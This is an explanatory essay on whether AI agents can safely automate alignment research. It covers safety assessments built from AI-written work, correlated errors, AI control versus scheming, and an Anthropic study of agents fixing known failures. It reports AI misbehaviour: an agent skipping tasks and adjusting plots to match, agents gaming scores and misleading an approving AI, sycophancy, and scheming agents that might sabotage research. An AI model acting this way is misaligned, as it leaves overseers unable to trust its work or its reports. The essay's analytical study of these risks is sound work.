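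In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Evaluators working inside a company could see the evidence before a launch, but they would also get to know the people whose work they were judging and would depend on the company for continued access.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review. It didn't block the review or remove anything from it, and the published text criticized the company's evidence. METR still wants future agreements to let a company remove sensitive information but not block a whole review. As long as a company can block reviews, readers can't tell whether the published ones are typical of all those that evaluators wrote.

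## A safety assessment built from AI-written research

An overall safety assessment is a judgment, based on all available evidence, of how likely a model is to be safe. Bowkis and colleagues say a developer might form one through a staff survey, like Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6, or through a formal risk report. They argue that if AI agents produce much of the evidence, the assessment could be convincing but badly wrong, even when no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

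### Using each model to assess the next

Several researchers have proposed versions of the plan that the paper examines. A developer starts with an agent that can run alignment experiments and confirms that it isn't scheming. This agent and human researchers then study a more capable successor and estimate the probability that it isn't scheming either. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the successor, which then helps assess the next model. People delegate more of the research each time, until their role resembles that of a funding body reviewing the results of a grant. Proponents hope that if each step is small, every model can handle the research needed to assess its successor.

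Each assessment also has to estimate whether people will be able to check the new agent's research well enough to judge the next model. Even an agent with no hidden goal could produce research that people can't check that well. Errors can also accumulate over successive assessments. If each of five assessments has a 95% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, there is a 23% chance that at least one is wrong.

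Bowkis and colleagues study a developer that believes it has aligned its next model but has not. They set aside two other ways for the plan to fail. A scheming agent might sabotage the research, or the researchers might find no way to align the model. In the second case, the developer would at least know this and could stop.

### Which premises have evidence

The argument starts from the claim that safety assessments depend on judgments that people make badly. These include what an honesty test on a weak model implies about a stronger one, how to combine many such results, and which research to pursue next. Bowkis and colleagues point to the history of science. Many 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible ether, and abandoned the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. The example shows that a whole field can share a mistake,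 but not how often alignment researchers do. Baig and colleagues found near-chance agreement among safety researchers, which is more direct evidence that the researchers' judgments are unreliable, though it could reflect random noise rather than a shared bias.

The next premise is that agents trained on flawed judgments will make errors that the judges miss. The experiments with a shopping assistant and with programming support this for small models and judges with little time or information, but nobody has shown it for alignment research.

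Human research also contains undetected errors, so the paper gives five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to find. The best supported is optimisation pressure, meaning that training for approval tends to leave the errors that judges don't notice.

Agents may also make alien mistakes, which reviewers miss because no person would make them. Bowkis and colleagues note that models can recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues. The model being tested might therefore recognise an AI-written test even after a reviewer has removed every obvious hint. So far, the evidence for alien mistakes consists of a few examples, and many documented failures look human. In Schwartz's physics project, Claude skipped tasks and adjusted plots until they matched, as a careless student might.

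AI research may be more correlated than human research because copies of a model share their weights, training and data. Schwartz found some evidence for this when Claude, GPT and Gemini sometimes all missed the same terms, even though different companies had trained them. But human researchers also share textbooks and fashions, and no study seems to have compared the two groups on alignment questions.

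Agents can already write more than people can read. This could make reviewers miss connections between studies, such as shared assumptions, but nobody has tested whether it does. The remaining reason is conjecture. Alignment methods for superhuman AI might rely on arguments that people can't follow, for example because they use unfamiliar concepts or patterns found across vast amounts of data.

The final premise is that alignment researchers can't safely learn from their mistakes. Physicists gave up the ether because later experiments counted against it. An over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a model that does irreversible harm before anyone finds the error. This premise is also about future models, since developers can still correct some mistakes about current models after release. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days. Nobody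 knows how capable models will be when that stops being true.

### Ten papers with one shared assumption

A developer can also reach a wrong conclusion by combining sound studies badly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that an agent has written ten papers, each giving evidence that its successor isn't scheming. All ten might assume the persona selection model, roughly the idea that training picks out one of the many characters a language model has learned to imitate. If this idea is wrong, all ten could be misleading in the same way.

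Suppose, for illustration, that each paper has a 90% chance of being favourable if the model is safe and a 30% chance if it isn't. Each favourable paper then triples the odds that the model is safe. Starting from even odds, ten independent favourable papers raise them to 3^10, or about 59,000 to 1.

Now suppose that all ten papers depend on one assumption, which has a 20% chance of being false. If it is false, each paper has a 90% chance of being favourable whether or not the model is safe. After n favourable papers, the odds that the model is safe are:

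0.9^n / (0.8 × 0.3^n + 0.2 × 0.9^n)

| Favourable papers | Odds if the papers are independent | Odds if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 |
| 4 | 81 to 1 | 4.8 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 5.0 to 1 |

After ten papers, the chance that the model is unsafe is therefore about one in six. More papers of the same kind would hardly change this, because the odds that the model is safe can never exceed 5 to 1. An unsafe model is very unlikely to produce a long run of favourable papers unless the assumption is false, and there was a 20% chance of that from the start. The unanimous results should also make the developer more suspicious of the assumption, since they raise the chance that it is false from 20% to 33%.

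The developer would learn more by testing the assumption. If a separate experiment reduced the chance that it was false to 5%, the same ten papers would give odds of about 20 to 1. Basing the papers on different assumptions would also help. If five papers depended on one assumption and five on an unrelated one, and each assumption had a 20% chance of being false, the odds would be about 24 to 1.

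To do either, the developer has to know what the papers have in common. It can easily see that two papers use the same technique for reading a model's internal states. Other connections are harder to find, such as a bias that all the human reviewers share. The connections can also change suddenly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a model that learns gradient hacking, which means manipulating how training changes it. Every paper that had assumed the model couldn't do this would fail at the same time.

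An agent could pick out a few key papers, leaving fewer connections to track, but the developer would then have to trust its choice. Safety engineers sometimes use Bayesian belief networks to diagram how uncertain claims depend on one another, but these can include only the connections that somebody has thought of.

Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to check. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies, and the first would score higher the more accurate those predictions were. The score would measure how much of the original research the new studies preserved, including any mistakes the originals shared. It wouldn't reveal those mistakes, but people would have a better chance of noticing them in five studies than in five hundred.

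### Human faults and commercial pressure

Bowkis and colleagues accept that human researchers also share assumptions and overlook errors, but they use their five reasons to argue that AI will add to these faults. Carlsmith adds that a reviewer often has good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good research, which helps when the work is hard to check. She may have much less evidence of this about an AI.

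The objection still has some force because nobody seems to have compared how many errors reviewers miss in human-written and AI-written alignment research. Without that comparison, the paper gives good reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to find, but it can't show how much harder.

Commercial pressure might solve part of the problem. Carlsmith notes that sycophancy and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) also hinder work that companies badly want to automate, including biology and the development of more capable AI. A sycophantic agent might endorse a company's flawed plan for building better AI, which would then fail. Companies therefore have strong reasons to find better ways of evaluating AI research, and some of those methods could carry over to alignment.

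He also sees limits to this, since mistakes in other fields may do less damage, and AI could automate its own development before it automates the other sciences, leaving little time to adapt their methods. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* added that companies can ultimately judge capabilities research by revenue and try again when it fails, but can judge alignment only by fallible human opinion. Carlsmith agreed that capabilities research may well be inherently easier to automate. A company that wrongly believed a future model was safe might lose nothing until the model did serious harm.

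### Training on questions people can check

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, proposes a way around flawed human judgment in *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* (2025). He suggests rewarding agents for how they investigate a question, such as whether they identify the important uncertainties and change their minds when the evidence changes. Graders would avoid questions on which they have strong opinions, like whether guns should be legal, and might instead ask how student loan policies affect university enrolment. The developer would then ask a group of agents, each trained slightly differently, questions whose answers people can't check, such as whether to deploy a model.

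Clymer thinks a developer should defer to the agents if they reach better conclusions than people would, even if the agents have some biases. He accepts that this works only if the agents make an honest effort from the start and continue to do so as their research gets harder. They might help by monitoring one another and correcting any agent that starts to drift from that effort.

In the comments, a critic replied that an agent trained to look as if it reasons well will produce work that looks well reasoned, and that people need time and expertise to tell whether it is. Clymer's method removes one source of error, graders' wish for a particular answer, but not their preference for confident or detailed reasoning, which could affect how they grade answers about student loans as much as answers about AI.

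Bowkis and colleagues raise a related problem. Suppose a developer wants an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest, and trains the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The tasks look similar, and the agent may learn a lot about how models behave. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent may learn only to predict their results. The developer also can't measure whether the agent's skill carries over to designing experiments without already being able to judge those experiments.

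Both sides favour a partial test. Clymer suggests training agents without any research published after 2020 and seeing how much of the later work they can discover. Bowkis and colleagues also propose testing agents on completed research they haven't seen. An agent that did well would show that it can find results that people came to accept. To learn whether it also avoids convincing errors, the developer should include questions on which experts first accepted a wrong answer and later corrected it.

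### Starting with experiments

Carlsmith's proposal relies on some kinds of research being easier to check than others. The easiest kind to check tries to improve a number, such as a benchmark score. In what he calls normal science, researchers also have to interpret experiments, but they can test their interpretations with further experiments or mathematics. Conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, can't be tested this way before someone has to rely on it, so people can only think and argue about it.

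He is fairly optimistic about automating alignment research that resembles normal science, because people have a good record of judging such work. Developers could then have agents run a huge number of experiments on how to evaluate AI research, including methods for breaking a hard judgment into easier ones and for reading a model's internal states. The results would help developers automate conceptual alignment research. The agents would need to match top human experts, which should make their work easier to check than a superhuman system's. *Can we safely automate alignment research* gives three conditions for success. Developers must find adequate ways to evaluate the research, prevent scheming or get good work despite it, and invest enough time, data, staff and computing power.

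One commenter doubted that experiments can be separated so neatly from conceptual work. He had found two estimates of how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating both experiments would only have confirmed both numbers. He thought they disagreed because one of the experiments measured something else. Carlsmith replied that once an AI suggests such an explanation, people can probably test it. The commenter answered that he can usually verify a problem an AI points out, but not its claim that nothing is missing.

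That last point matters a lot for a safety assessment, which has to rule out important omissions. Carlsmith writes that any adequate safety case is at least partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. He hopes this won't take much new conceptual work from AI. So he partly agrees with Bowkis and colleagues. Both expect experiments to be the easier part, but he is more confident that progress on them will make the final judgment manageable.

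Breaking that judgment into smaller ones may not be enough. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods for doing this, including debate, lack a good way to combine the answers when they are probabilities that depend on one another. A person might correctly judge each of the ten papers that share an assumption and still end up with odds of 59,000 to 1.

### Convincing error or scheming

Researchers also disagree about whether convincing but wrong research is a greater danger than scheming. The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks it is. In the scenario he considers most typical, a company asks an early, fairly capable AI to work out how to align much more powerful systems. The AI produces a plausible solution that doesn't work, and the company, unable to tell, builds the more powerful system. Showing that the early AI wasn't scheming would not prevent this, because its solution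 would still be wrong. Wentworth therefore thinks AI control, which aims to keep AIs from doing serious harm even if they try to, addresses only a small part of the risk.

Buck Shlegeris, who works on control at Redwood Research, replied that stopping early AIs from escaping or sabotaging research is valuable in many possible futures. He was unconvinced that control should get less than about 20% of AI safety effort, though he did not claim that it is a complete plan. He also counts getting useful research from a scheming AI as part of control.

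Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, shares Wentworth's worry and wants to make AIs less prone to convincing errors, even though this would probably make them more capable too. A critic objected that an AI that produces convincing errors just doesn't work very well, so if its safety ideas sound good but fail, its ideas for building more powerful AI should fail too. Demski answered that a company can quickly test whether a change makes a model more capable in the short term and discard those that don't. It can't test long-term effects as easily, so errors about those are more likely to remain.

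The critic also doubted that AI needs to mislead anyone for things to go wrong, since people already convince themselves that they have solved alignment. An AI that honestly answered "I don't know" might not stop them. Demski agreed that honest answers wouldn't help with companies that ignore them, but he thought it much better for an early AI to admit ignorance than to give a convincing wrong answer.

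The evidence doesn't settle which danger is greater. Convincing errors are common in current AI research, while Greenblatt and Carlsmith both think current models probably aren't scheming. But more capable models could start to scheme, and even a rare schemer could do great damage. Carlsmith points out that scheming would also make evaluation harder, because a scheming agent might design its errors to pass a particular check or withhold good research it could have done. A developer therefore can't fully trust its checks on an agent's research until it has dealt with scheming.

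### Fixes scored on benchmarks set in advance

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) is an Anthropic study in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce ten known alignment failures in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, and people had already chosen how to measure success in reducing them.

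For each failure, the researchers chose three to five benchmarks. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods, trained the model for about half an hour each time, and received scores without seeing the test questions. The total score was a geometric mean of the improvements, so an agent scored zero if it failed to improve the result on even one benchmark. Each agent also had to describe its method in a short paper before seeing the result and couldn't change the description afterwards.

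On all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not known about. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large and mostly held in Petri, an automated audit in which another AI invents new scenarios to provoke the failure. The improvement did not carry over when the agents optimised for only one benchmark, so using several varied benchmarks seems to have mattered.

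The agents also beat ideas from 28 safety researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers submitted ideas. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison was uneven. The researchers had up to eight hours to write an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The result is good evidence that agents can search through many methods cheaply, but not that they have better research judgment.

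An AI monitor flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight attempts, the agent misled the AI that approved proposals. None of the flagged methods was among those the study reported, but these figures exclude any cheating the monitor missed.

The study also shows how a check set in advance can miss a loss of performance. The researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. According to the appendix of the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the reported methods lowered the instruction-following score on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The methods still passed because the test was too small for a drop of less than about 11 to 13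 points to reliably count as significant.

Any one of these drops could be due to chance. If training had no effect and the ten comparisons were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because the study used only five models for the ten failures and some comparisons share a starting score. But even if there were effectively only five independent comparisons, all five scores would fall by chance only about 3% of the time. Training therefore probably did lower the scores, although no single comparison was enough to show it.

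The two versions of the study also describe its measures differently. The blog version says that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works, while the paper refers to benchmarks or evaluations specified in advance. The paper's wording is more accurate, because other AIs grade some of the benchmarks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran the main audits and judged them.

One experiment came close to the plan Bowkis and colleagues describe. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best solution, which used only about 2,400 training examples, scored 65% on a Petri audit covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 had optimised for this audit, so the score is weaker evidence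 of general improvement than the results on benchmarks the agents hadn't known about.

The study supports Carlsmith's view that agents can already do useful alignment research when experiments provide a clear measure of success. People still chose the ten failures and inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each candidate benchmark. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to research that is harder to supervise. They also accept that agents have nothing to optimise for when a failure is new or too rare to have a benchmark. A developer that cited these ten improvements in a safety assessment would also have to decide whether good behaviour in tests predicts good behaviour in deployment, because the value of all ten as evidence of safety depends on it.
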